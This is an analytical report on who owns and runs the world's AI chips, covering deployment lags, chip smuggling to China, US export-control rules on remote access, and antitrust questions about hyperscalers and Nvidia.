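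Epoch AI will also need to revise its assumptions about AMD's customers. It has so far assigned AMD's chips mainly to Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reports a deal that would make Anthropic a major user.

### Chips sold but not yet running

Even when the owner is clear, a chip provides no compute until it is running. The table applies different deployment lags to Epoch AI's estimated sales totals. The last row uses the total sold by the end of 2024.

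| Deployment lag | Running at the end of 2025 | Sold but not running |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million H100e | 0% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 20% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 40% |
| Four quarters | 6.9 million | 66% |

The percentages are high because vendors sold about two-thirds of the total in 2025, so even a delay of a few months leaves millions of H100e uninstalled. The number of uninstalled chips can also rise every quarter without installation slowing.

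CoreWeave provides the best evidence for a short lag. In May 2025 it told investors that installation took about three months from delivery to first revenue. It made Nvidia's GB200 racks generally available in February 2025, one quarter after Nvidia first booked substantial Blackwell sales. It deployed the next version in July, a few months after those sales began. By the end of the year, installation took only weeks once a building was ready.

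These disclosures don't establish the average lag for the whole industry. CoreWeave's launch dates for new chips show how quickly it installed the first racks, and later ones may have taken longer. The figure of a few weeks leaves out any time the chips spent waiting for the building to be ready. CoreWeave has more reason than a hyperscaler to install chips quickly, because almost all its income comes from renting them out. Nvidia may also book a sale to a server maker before CoreWeave receives the chips.

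### The warehouse dispute

Ed Zitron, a writer and critic of the AI industry, argues in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026) that the real lag is much longer. He estimates that GPUs worth over $200 billion are sitting in warehouses. He attributes nearly all of Nvidia's revenue growth to speculative purchases by hyperscalers and neoclouds that "take years to install its GPUs".

One basis for the figure is $374 billion of construction in progress, the accounting item for money companies have spent on assets not yet in service. It includes chips awaiting installation, but also unfinished buildings and power equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that IT equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. The share should be smaller for unfinished projects, because companies put up the building first and install the chips last. Two-thirds of $374 billion is about $250 billion, which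 seems to support Zitron but should therefore overstate the IT equipment in that total.

A simple example gives a sense of the difference. Suppose that money spent on buildings and power waits a year on average before the site opens, and money spent on IT equipment waits half a year. IT equipment then makes up this share of construction in progress:

$$\frac{\frac{2}{3} \times 0.5}{\frac{2}{3} \times 0.5 + \frac{1}{3} \times 1} = 50\%$$

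If IT equipment makes up half of the $374 billion, its share is $187 billion. If it waits only three months, its share falls to a third, or about $125 billion. These waiting times are made up, and companies that lease their buildings would have relatively more IT equipment in this item. Still, a lag of a little over two quarters could account for $200 billion.

Nvidia's sales lead to a similar conclusion. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, during which Zitron published his article, so $200 billion is slightly less than two quarters' sales at that rate. Because sales were lower in earlier quarters and the revenue includes networking equipment, $200 billion of uninstalled GPUs would imply a lag of between two and three quarters. Zitron's figure could therefore be about right even if companies don't take years to install their chips.

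A two-year lag between sale and installation is inconsistent with the compute already in use. Only about 2.5 million H100e existed in early 2024, and OpenAI and xAI alone were using almost that much by the end of 2025. Nvidia began selling Blackwells in large numbers in late 2024, and xAI had about 110,000 of them running at Colossus 2 by October 2025.

Zitron has better evidence that Microsoft is slow to install its chips. He and the Guardian reported in August 2026, based on a source familiar with Microsoft's capacity, that the company had about 2.2 million GPUs. Zitron calculated that those in operation, mostly H100s and H200s, amounted to 1.993 GW. Bloomberg later reported that about 2 GW of Microsoft's 12 GW of data-centre capacity was for AI chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also said the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in.

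The two 2 GW figures may not measure the same thing. Zitron's numbers work out to about 906 watts per GPU, well below the 1,470 watts of IT power that an H100 needs, so he may have counted only the chips' own power. If Bloomberg's figure is IT power, 2 GW would power about 1.4 million H100s, well short of 2.2 million.

The number of GPUs is more useful for estimating the lag. The 2.2 million GPUs would provide 2.2 million H100e if none were Blackwells and 3.9 million if half were. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft already owned 3.4 million H100e at the end of 2025. By the summer of 2026, Microsoft may therefore have been running only about as much compute as it had owned two or more quarters earlier. However, Zitron couldn't establish whether the count included chips reserved for OpenAI. If it didn't, the lag was shorter.

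Slow construction of announced data centres is weaker evidence, because companies have little reason to buy chips for a site that is still being planned. *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, an earlier article by Zitron in Where's Your Ed At, says that only 33% of announced US data centres are being built. SemiAnalysis attributes similar claims, that half of the data centres due in 2026 are delayed, to forecasts that take announcements at face value. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest because it sells a competing forecast, but its objection applies to any count that treats an announcement as a building project.

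The evidence fits a lag between sale and operation of one quarter or less at CoreWeave and perhaps two or more at Microsoft. If all five hyperscalers took two quarters to get their chips running and all other owners took one, the five would have had about 8.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and the others about 4.8 million. The five would then have held about 64% of running compute, compared with 71% of the compute sold.

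## Where the chips are, and export controls

A table of owners shows who controls a chip but not which country it is in. Google's roughly 5 million H100 equivalents are counted the same way whether they are in Iowa or Singapore. Export controls depend on the country, and can also depend on the nationality of a customer who rents the chip.

A country's companies can have a larger or smaller role in the AI industry than its territory does. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory to only one. They link Vietnamese companies to one position and Vietnamese territory to four. They add that neither kind of link alone shows that a government has control.

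Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports dataset, launched on 27 October 2026, estimates where chips are. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

The 72% is close to the five hyperscalers' 71% by coincidence, since it measures where compute is located rather than who owns it. Comparing location with ownership gives a rough lower bound on how much compute US companies have abroad. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI owned about 78% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If 72% was in the United States, these seven companies must have had at least 6% of the world's compute in other countries. The true figure is higher because other owners also have chips in the United States. Neither dataset shows which of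 the seven companies' chips are abroad.

The US share is close to the roughly 75% that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found in older, site-based data. This agreement is decent evidence for the US figure, since one estimate comes from lists of sites and the other from customs records. The paper's 15% figure for China is less reliable, because its list missed most of the US cloud companies' chips and a few large Chinese systems could have changed the result a lot.

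### From customs records to national shares

The imports dataset combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. In outline, the calculation for each country is:

$$\text{compute in the country} = \text{imports} - \text{re-exports} + \text{domestic production kept at home}$$

Domestic production matters most for China, because a Huawei chip installed in a Chinese data centre never crosses a border. Nearly every other country's AI chips come from Taiwan, often through a third country where a manufacturer puts them into servers.

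Customs data are a poor measure of AI chip shipments because most international trade data use six-digit codes, and the code for integrated circuits combines AI chips with many others. The United States has a more detailed code for GPUs, but imports under it are far below what Nvidia's production at TSMC would suggest (Federal Reserve, 2026). Most GPUs probably enter the country inside servers, which have a different code. The same problem affects chips in general. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import, on net, about 15% of the world's chip production, but its official chip imports are only $40 billion, or 3% of the world total.

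Even with the right customs code, trade records mostly give values in dollars, and a dollar buys much more compute in some chips than in others. China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's weak H20s, which equal about 220,000 H100e, or 12,000 per billion dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The two largest alleged smuggling cases involved many of the newer B200s and work out to 56,000 to 65,000 H100e per billion dollars. Anyone who converted China's imports into compute without knowing the chip models could be wrong by a factor of five.

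### Re-exports

Suppose a server maker in Malaysia imports GPUs from Taiwan, builds them into servers and ships the servers to China. Adding up imports would count the GPUs twice, once in Malaysia and once in China. Subtracting Malaysia's exports fixes this only if Malaysia records them correctly.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A researcher who relied on Malaysia's records would therefore count $3.2 billion of servers as being in Malaysia that China's records place in China. If these were all AI servers with the same mix of chips as in the two large smuggling cases, they would contain 180,000 to 210,000 H100e, or about 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

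Smuggling isn't the only possible explanation. Importing countries usually record where a product was made, while exporting countries record its expected destination. A server made in Malaysia that reached China through Singapore could appear as a Malaysian product in China's data and as an export to Singapore in Malaysia's. Some of the servers could also be ordinary ones without AI chips.

Hong Kong causes a similar difficulty because UN trade data treat it as separate from mainland China, while US export-control law treats it as part of China. In the UN data, a chip that passes through Hong Kong counts as an export twice. The choice now matters because about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). The United States had approved some H200 exports to China, but Beijing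 hadn't allowed imports on a large scale. An H200 counts as one H100e, so this stockpile is larger than all the Nvidia compute that mainland China had officially bought by the end of 2025. It equals about 3% of the 20 million H100e that vendors had sold worldwide by then, or about 1.5% of the roughly 40 million they had probably sold by September 2026.

### Chinese companies' share

In the owners dataset, Chinese companies had about 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, half the share in the imports dataset. Epoch AI calculated the 5% figure from chips Nvidia sold openly to Chinese customers and all of Huawei's AI chips.

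The Nvidia part of China's estimated total is mainly H20s, H800s and A800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with successive versions of the US export rules. Epoch AI assumes that all of them went to China, though Nvidia sold about $500 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China. It also assigns China between 10% and 20% of the A100s sold before the first controls took effect in October 2022. Together these chips come to about 400,000 H100e, more than half of them from H20s.

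Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's chips to China because it has found no significant sales abroad. Measured by rated performance, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of compute in China, though Epoch AI warns that real performance may differ.

Smuggled chips are a separate category. Adding them to the official 5% brings China close to the 10% in the imports dataset:

| Source of China's compute | H100e, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
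|---|---|---|
| Official Nvidia purchases | 0.40 million | 2% |
| Huawei | about 0.65 million | 3% |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 0.66 million (0.29–1.6 million) | 3% (1.5–8%) |
| Total | about 1.7 million | 8.5% (7–13%) |

Smuggling therefore probably explains most of the gap between the two datasets. Chinese import records may well include many smuggled chips, because reselling export-controlled chips is legal in China. Importers have more reason to hide them from American officials than from Chinese customs.

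Cambricon's chips account for little of the remainder. Epoch AI now includes them in its sales dataset, but even if all 110,000 AI chips that Cambricon sold in 2025 were as fast as an H100, they would add only half a percentage point.

Timing probably doesn't explain the gap either. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, so China's share of the world's stock should have fallen during the year unless China imported or smuggled many more chips. The H200s in Hong Kong could explain much of the gap if the imports dataset counts them as China's. Otherwise, the remaining gap of one or two percentage points is well within the uncertainty about smuggling.

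### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI estimates that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. This is a median estimate, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and is about as much compute as xAI had at the end of 2025. If the true figure were at the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's compute.

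The low end is better supported than the high end. Indictments and press investigations cover almost 300,000 H100e of allegedly diverted or missing chips. Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is higher because much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch doesn't know whether the reported cases make up most of the trade or a small part of it.

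Other estimates are lower but well within Epoch AI's interval. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100e for the same two years, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The overlap is weak confirmation because both estimates build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.

Estimates in chips and in H100e are easy to confuse. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e corresponds to a similar number of chips, about 466,000. Many of these are Blackwells, which count as more than two H100e each.

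Smuggling can also distort estimates of who owns chips outside China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 may have gone to China, or some may have been in storage or transit. A count based on purchases would attribute all 136,000 to Megaspeed.

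### The AI Diffusion Framework

The US government came close to regulating where individual companies put their chips. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, published the AI Diffusion Framework. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country and the company.

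Large cloud companies from the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could apply for a general approval to build data centres in most of the world. An approved company had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the United States and these allies, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. A US company also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. The next table applies these percentages to Epoch AI's ownership estimates for the end of 2025.

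| Company | Estimated H100e | Minimum in the US | Maximum outside the US and allies | Maximum in one such country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 2.5 million | 1.25 million | 350,000 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 million | 1.7 million | 850,000 | 238,000 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 1.25 million | 625,000 | 175,000 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 1.13 million | 563,000 | 158,000 |
| Oracle | 1.05 million | 525,000 | 263,000 | 74,000 |

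Public data can be used to test the first two limits for the five companies as a group. About 18% of the world's compute is outside the United States and China. If the five owned all of it, it would be just over 25% of their compute (18 ÷ 71), assuming they had almost nothing in China, so they would easily have met the 50% minimum. Even if none of it were in allied countries, they would have been only just over the 25% maximum. Other companies own some of this compute and some of it is in allied countries, so the five would almost certainly have met the maximum too.

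The same data can't show whether any single company met the limits. Oracle owned about 5% of the world's compute, so all of its chips could have been outside the United States without contradicting the national totals. To check the 7% limit, regulators would have needed each company's compute in every country, on the same date and in the same unit as its worldwide total. They would also have needed a rule for shared chips, such as whether chips Microsoft rented from a neocloud in India counted toward Microsoft's 7% or the neocloud's.

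Outside estimates of a company's total are also too imprecise for a limit of this kind. Google's 7% could be anything from 308,000 to 406,000 H100e, depending on how many TPUs it has. When Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in March 2026, Amazon's implied limit fell from about 224,000 to 175,000.

The companies know where their own chips are, so BIS could have required them to report the locations, but it would have needed a way to check the reports. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University have studied one option, location verification, which helps regulators find out where a chip is. Combined with reliable company totals, location verification could have helped BIS enforce the Diffusion Framework's limits.

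BIS never enforced the framework. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the framework, and it formally did so in November 2026, in the same rule that introduced controls on remote access.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced Nvidia chips in other countries, even though Nvidia couldn't sell them the same chips. These rented chips don't appear under China in any of the figures above. ByteDance, for instance, is an Oracle cloud customer, but the owners dataset counts the chips it rents as Oracle's.

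*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a company to get a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume of computing power" to certain customers. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

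The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that US export rules use for chips. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the threshold in H100e is:

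$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758$$

The threshold is equivalent to about 300 B200s, or just over four of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. That is less than a thousandth of Oracle's estimated compute, and the uncertainty in Oracle's total is hundreds of times larger than the threshold. No ownership estimate could show whether Oracle supplies a Chinese customer with more than the threshold.

Epoch AI's users dataset comes closer to measuring what the rule regulates, but it covers five US developers and no Chinese ones. Verifying a chip's location wouldn't be enough either, because its user can change from an Australian bank to a Chinese AI lab while the chip stays in the same rack in Malaysia. Under the rule, a data centre that starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence even if it bought its chips earlier for another purpose.

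An exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media companies, makes the rule harder to check. ByteDance could use the same rented chips to recommend videos or to train a language model, so BIS would have to know what the chips are used for as well as who rents them. Outsiders can't tell how chips are used even at Meta, where estimates of the AI lab's share of the company's compute range from a third to four-fifths.

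The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as one system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese company might try to rent less than 758 H100e at each of many unconnected sites. This would not help much with training a large model, which needs many chips working closely together, but it could work for running smaller models.

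The rule may leave a larger gap for chips inside the United States. It controls exports and transfers abroad, and its summary refers to overseas data centres, so it doesn't seem to stop a Chinese company from renting chips located in Texas.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to other countries. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Ownership data are more useful here, because they show that most of the world's compute belongs to companies that could qualify for the exemption. However, many smuggling allegations involve smaller Asian cloud companies, which are in the "Other" category, where the data are weakest.

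### First responses

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

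Morrison Foerster expects the rule to have major consequences for a wide range of industries. It suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites; BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The firm also considers some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal "contestable".

Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't could face restrictions on future chip purchases. The applications could give BIS a much better record of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, but US law generally keeps export licence applications confidential, so public estimates may not improve.

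## What ownership shares say about market power

Export-control officials care about who gets to use a chip. Competition authorities care about what its owner can charge, and whether the owner can hold back companies that depend on it. The argument that five companies with 71% of the world's AI compute have market power goes roughly like this:

1. Companies need AI chips to build and run competitive AI models.
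2. A few companies own most of the chips.
3. Everyone else has to rent from those few, because they can't get enough compute anywhere else.
4. The few owners can therefore charge more than they could under competition, or favour their own AI products over those of their tenants.

Ownership data are direct evidence only that a few companies own most of the chips. Even for that claim, they don't measure what a competition authority would measure.

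Frontier developers need AI chips. Anthropic's compute costs were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a 10% rise in the price of compute would have cost it almost 6% of its revenue. Most other businesses pay for access to a model rather than owning or renting chips, so the number of good models competing for their money matters more to them. Expensive compute affects them only to the extent that developers pass on the cost.

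### Why a share of chips isn't a market share

Authorities define a market by what buyers can substitute. The usual test imagines a single company that controls every product in a proposed market and asks whether it could profitably raise the price by a small amount, often 5%. If too many customers would switch to something outside the proposed market, the market is too narrow. With a price increase *t* and a profit margin *m*, both as fractions of the original price, the increase pays off if the company loses less than this share of its sales:

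$$\frac{t}{m+t}$$

Suppose one company controlled all the Nvidia chips for rent and earned a 50% margin on each hour. A 5% price increase would raise its profit if customers cancelled less than 0.05 ÷ 0.55 = 9% of their hours. If customers moved more than 9% of their hours to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, those chips would belong in the same market. Ownership shares don't show how many hours customers would move. Anthropic already runs its models on all three kinds of chip, but many customers have software written for Nvidia chips, and TPUs may have no spare capacity when those customers want to switch.

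Meta owns 11% of the world's AI compute but has no cloud business, so developers normally can't rent chips from it. Google uses only about half of its compute to serve outside customers, and part of that half runs its own Gemini models. A competition authority might still consider chips that owners keep for themselves, because the owners could rent them out if prices rose. SpaceX did this in May 2026, when it rented a whole data centre to Anthropic.

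The cloud market is the one that authorities have studied, and the companies rank in the opposite order there. The worldwide cloud shares below come from *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026).

| Company | Share of AI compute, end of 2025 | Share of the cloud market |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 14% |
| Microsoft | 17% | 21% |
| Amazon | 12.5% | 28% |
| Meta | 11% | None |

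Cloud revenue also includes storage, databases and ordinary computing, so it isn't a good measure of the market for AI chips either. A rough estimate for AI chips alone leaves out Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies, and counts half of Google's compute and all of Microsoft's, Amazon's, Oracle's and CoreWeave's. The biggest unknown is how much of the "Other" category is for rent:

| Part of "Other" that is for rent | Microsoft | Google and Amazon, each | Oracle | CoreWeave | HHI |
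|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 18% | 8% | 6% | 1,390–1,540 |
| Half | 28% | 21% | 9% | 7% | 1,805–1,905 |
| None | 33% | 24% | 10% | 8% | 2,440 |

The estimate treats chips that Microsoft and Amazon use themselves as if they were for rent, which overstates both companies' shares. It also counts chips that one customer has reserved for years, although no new customer can rent them. Even so, the HHI for the rental market could be nearly twice the HHI for all owners, which is between 1,250 and 1,350.

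### The US merger thresholds

The current US merger guidelines date from December 2023. According to The Global Legal Post, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decided to keep them at the start of the second Trump administration. Under the guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger would harm competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. The merging companies can try to rebut this presumption.

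A merger between companies with shares *a* and *b* raises the HHI by:

$$(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab$$

If Microsoft bought CoreWeave, the merged company would own 21% of the world's stock of AI chips. The HHI for that stock would rise by 2 × 17 × 4.26 ≈ 145 points but stay below 1,500, so the deal wouldn't trigger the presumption. In the rental market, the merged company would have a share of at least 31% and the HHI would rise by at least 310 points, so the deal would trigger the presumption in all three rows of the table. In this example, the definition of the market matters more than any plausible error in the chip counts.

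On the vendor side, the HHI is at least 4,550, far above the threshold under any reasonable definition. Nvidia has 65% of the market, so its purchase of any vendor with more than about 0.8% would add over 100 points to the HHI. The presumption would therefore apply if Nvidia tried to buy almost any established rival. A start-up could fall below 0.8%, but the guidelines also cover deals that remove a potential competitor or entrench a dominant company.

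These thresholds are only for judging mergers, so HHIs of 4,550 and 1,250 don't show whether Nvidia and the hyperscalers, respectively, have broken the law. Where there is no merger, US authorities can use the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation and attempts to monopolise, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains. A large share can help show that a company has monopoly power, but the authorities must also show that it gained or kept that power through improper conduct.

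### Whether developers can go elsewhere

The largest developers each have several suppliers. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, has arranged its own supply of TPUs and has a deal for AMD chips. OpenAI uses Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has designed a chip with Broadcom. None of the five hyperscalers, acting alone, could shut either company out of AI.

Some of these alternatives are less independent than they look. Google designs the TPUs that Anthropic leases, and SpaceX owns a rival AI developer. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds, which leaves fewer chips for other customers. A start-up also can't finance its own chips on the scale Anthropic did.

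Compute was scarce in 2026, when rental prices rose and Anthropic paid extra for short-term capacity. Higher prices alone don't show market power, because prices also rise in a competitive market when demand exceeds supply. Stronger evidence would be owners holding back capacity to keep prices high, and there is little evidence of that. The five hyperscalers are sharply increasing their capital spending, and Microsoft had idle chips because it couldn't plug them in.

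The scarcity still gives owners more choice about whom to serve. A developer that loses a supplier can find another within weeks when capacity is plentiful, but might wait a year in a shortage, even if no owner has done anything wrong.

### Whether owners would favour their own AI

Google and Microsoft rent chips to developers whose AI products compete with their own. Whether either company would profit from cutting off a developer depends on how many of the developer's customers would switch to the company's own products.

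Suppose Google rents Anthropic a megawatt of compute for $12.5 million and Anthropic earns $50 million from it, in line with Dylan Patel's estimates. If Google took the megawatt back, it would lose the rent but could use the chips to serve Gemini customers. Ignoring other costs, it would come out ahead if it captured more than this share of Anthropic's lost revenue:

$$\frac{12.5}{50 \times u}$$

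Here *u* is the fraction of the lost capacity that Anthropic can't replace. If it can't replace any, Google needs to capture 25% of the lost revenue, which is conceivable. If it replaces half, Google needs 50%. If it replaces three-quarters or more, Google can't gain even by capturing all of it. The incentive to favour in-house products therefore depends mostly on whether tenants can get capacity elsewhere, which an ownership share doesn't measure.

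Google and Amazon also own stakes in Anthropic, so they would bear part of any loss they caused it. A chip owner could favour its own lab in less drastic ways, such as giving it the newest chips first. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect, since neither Google nor Meta publishes how much compute its AI lab gets.

### What investigators found about the clouds

The FTC can order companies to hand over contracts and internal documents. In January 2025 its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity and rights to a share of revenue. To varying degrees, they had also received rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the money on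 their partner's cloud, so part of each investment came back to the partner as revenue.

FTC staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and engineers, and for OpenAI and Anthropic to switch clouds. They also found that the cloud companies could get sensitive technical and business information about their partners, which might help the cloud companies compete. The staff didn't conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law. Some of the partnership terms are now out of date because Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated theirs in April 2026.

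In its July 2025 final decision on the whole cloud market, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) together took as much as 70% of UK customers' cloud spending, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. At 70%, their shares would add at least 2,450 points to the HHI. The CMA also found technical and commercial barriers to switching providers.

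ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’* reports that the CMA argued Microsoft's software licensing terms encourage customers to run Windows Server on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, instead of on competing clouds. The CMA concluded that this made AWS and Google less competitive. A top-five share counts all three companies together, so it doesn't measure the advantage that, according to the CMA, Microsoft gained over the other two without owning more chips. Microsoft and AWS both objected to the CMA's report.

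AI played only a small part in the decision. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* reports that the CMA thought AI had a limited effect on cloud competition at the time but expected that effect to grow, partly because cloud companies and AI developers have close ties.

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating whether Microsoft and AWS have "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on interoperability and on egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud, Tech Policy Press reports. It also opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, but none into Amazon. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, Macfarlanes calls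 the decision "a surprise move" and expects it to prompt questions about whether the CMA is under-using its new powers.

The European Union went further on 8 December 2026, when the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law for large digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to come under the law. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, among other conditions. Kirkwood explains that cloud companies had avoided designation because they mostly sell to businesses under contracts that make individual users hard to count.

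The European Commission therefore relied on other evidence. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites the two companies' size, their leading position for nearly two decades and proprietary features that make it hard for businesses to leave. It adds that large investments in AI reinforce these advantages. In its preliminary findings, reported in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the Commission said that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" and that the companies seemed to keep a large part of the extra demand that AI creates.

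The Commission didn't designate Google Cloud, although Google owns more AI compute than either Amazon or Microsoft. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft has objected to the omission and that Amazon plans to challenge its own designation in court. Google has fewer customers locked into its cloud, so leaving it out makes sense if lock-in is the main concern, but would make much less sense if the concern were control of AI chips.

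Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, and breaches can cost them up to 10% of their worldwide annual revenue. They will have to let customers move data out continuously and switch between software services on their clouds. Neither duty requires them to rent scarce chips to rival AI developers. The Commission is still investigating whether the DMA's rules suit cloud services.

### The Nvidia investigations

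The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia for years. The investigation covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. France has its own antitrust investigation into the company.

The most relevant question for chip owners is how Nvidia decides who gets its chips in a shortage. Officials are asking whether it offered customers larger allocations if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese news report based on Reuters. If so, Nvidia would be using its strength in one product to win sales in others. Public data could show how many GPUs a company received, but not what it had to buy to get them. The investigation doesn't prove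 wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit.

In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models, and hired its founder and several other executives instead of buying the company. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) values the deal at $17 billion, while Stan gives $20 billion. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, expects that to be hard to prove, because the licence is non-exclusive and antitrust law generally focuses on whether control of a company has changed hands. Nvidia says the deal promotes innovation and benefits consumers.

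Market shares are a poor guide to deals like Nvidia's with Groq. Groq probably supplied well under 0.8% of the world's AI compute, so even an outright purchase might not have raised the HHI by 100 points. But the price suggests that Nvidia valued Groq for its technology and staff, not its existing sales.

Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, wouldn't change the chip HHI. According to Stan, officials are examining whether Nvidia could hurt its rivals by controlling such an important channel for distributing AI models. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

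### Bargaining between vendors, clouds and developers

The hyperscalers are powerful sellers of compute, but they buy most of their chips from Nvidia, which has more market power than any of them. They account for over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, yet their discount is only 5% to 10%, less than such large buyers would usually hope for. They probably don't get a larger discount because other customers would take the chips and the five hyperscalers compete with one another for them.

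Nvidia has helped create customers other than the hyperscalers by investing in neoclouds. These investments weaken the hyperscalers as sellers, because developers have more places to rent chips, and as buyers, because Nvidia has more customers. They don't reduce anyone's dependence on Nvidia. The Justice Department's interest in Nvidia's stakes in other companies suggests that officials don't assume such investments benefit competition.

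Designing their own chips gives Google and Amazon more leverage over Nvidia than Meta or Oracle has. But even Google, which gets far more compute per dollar from TPUs, can't simply stop buying from Nvidia. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst who claims that TPU shortages have forced Google to buy large numbers of Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia chips are still the most popular among customers, so a cloud company that sharply cut its Nvidia purchases would risk losing business to rivals.

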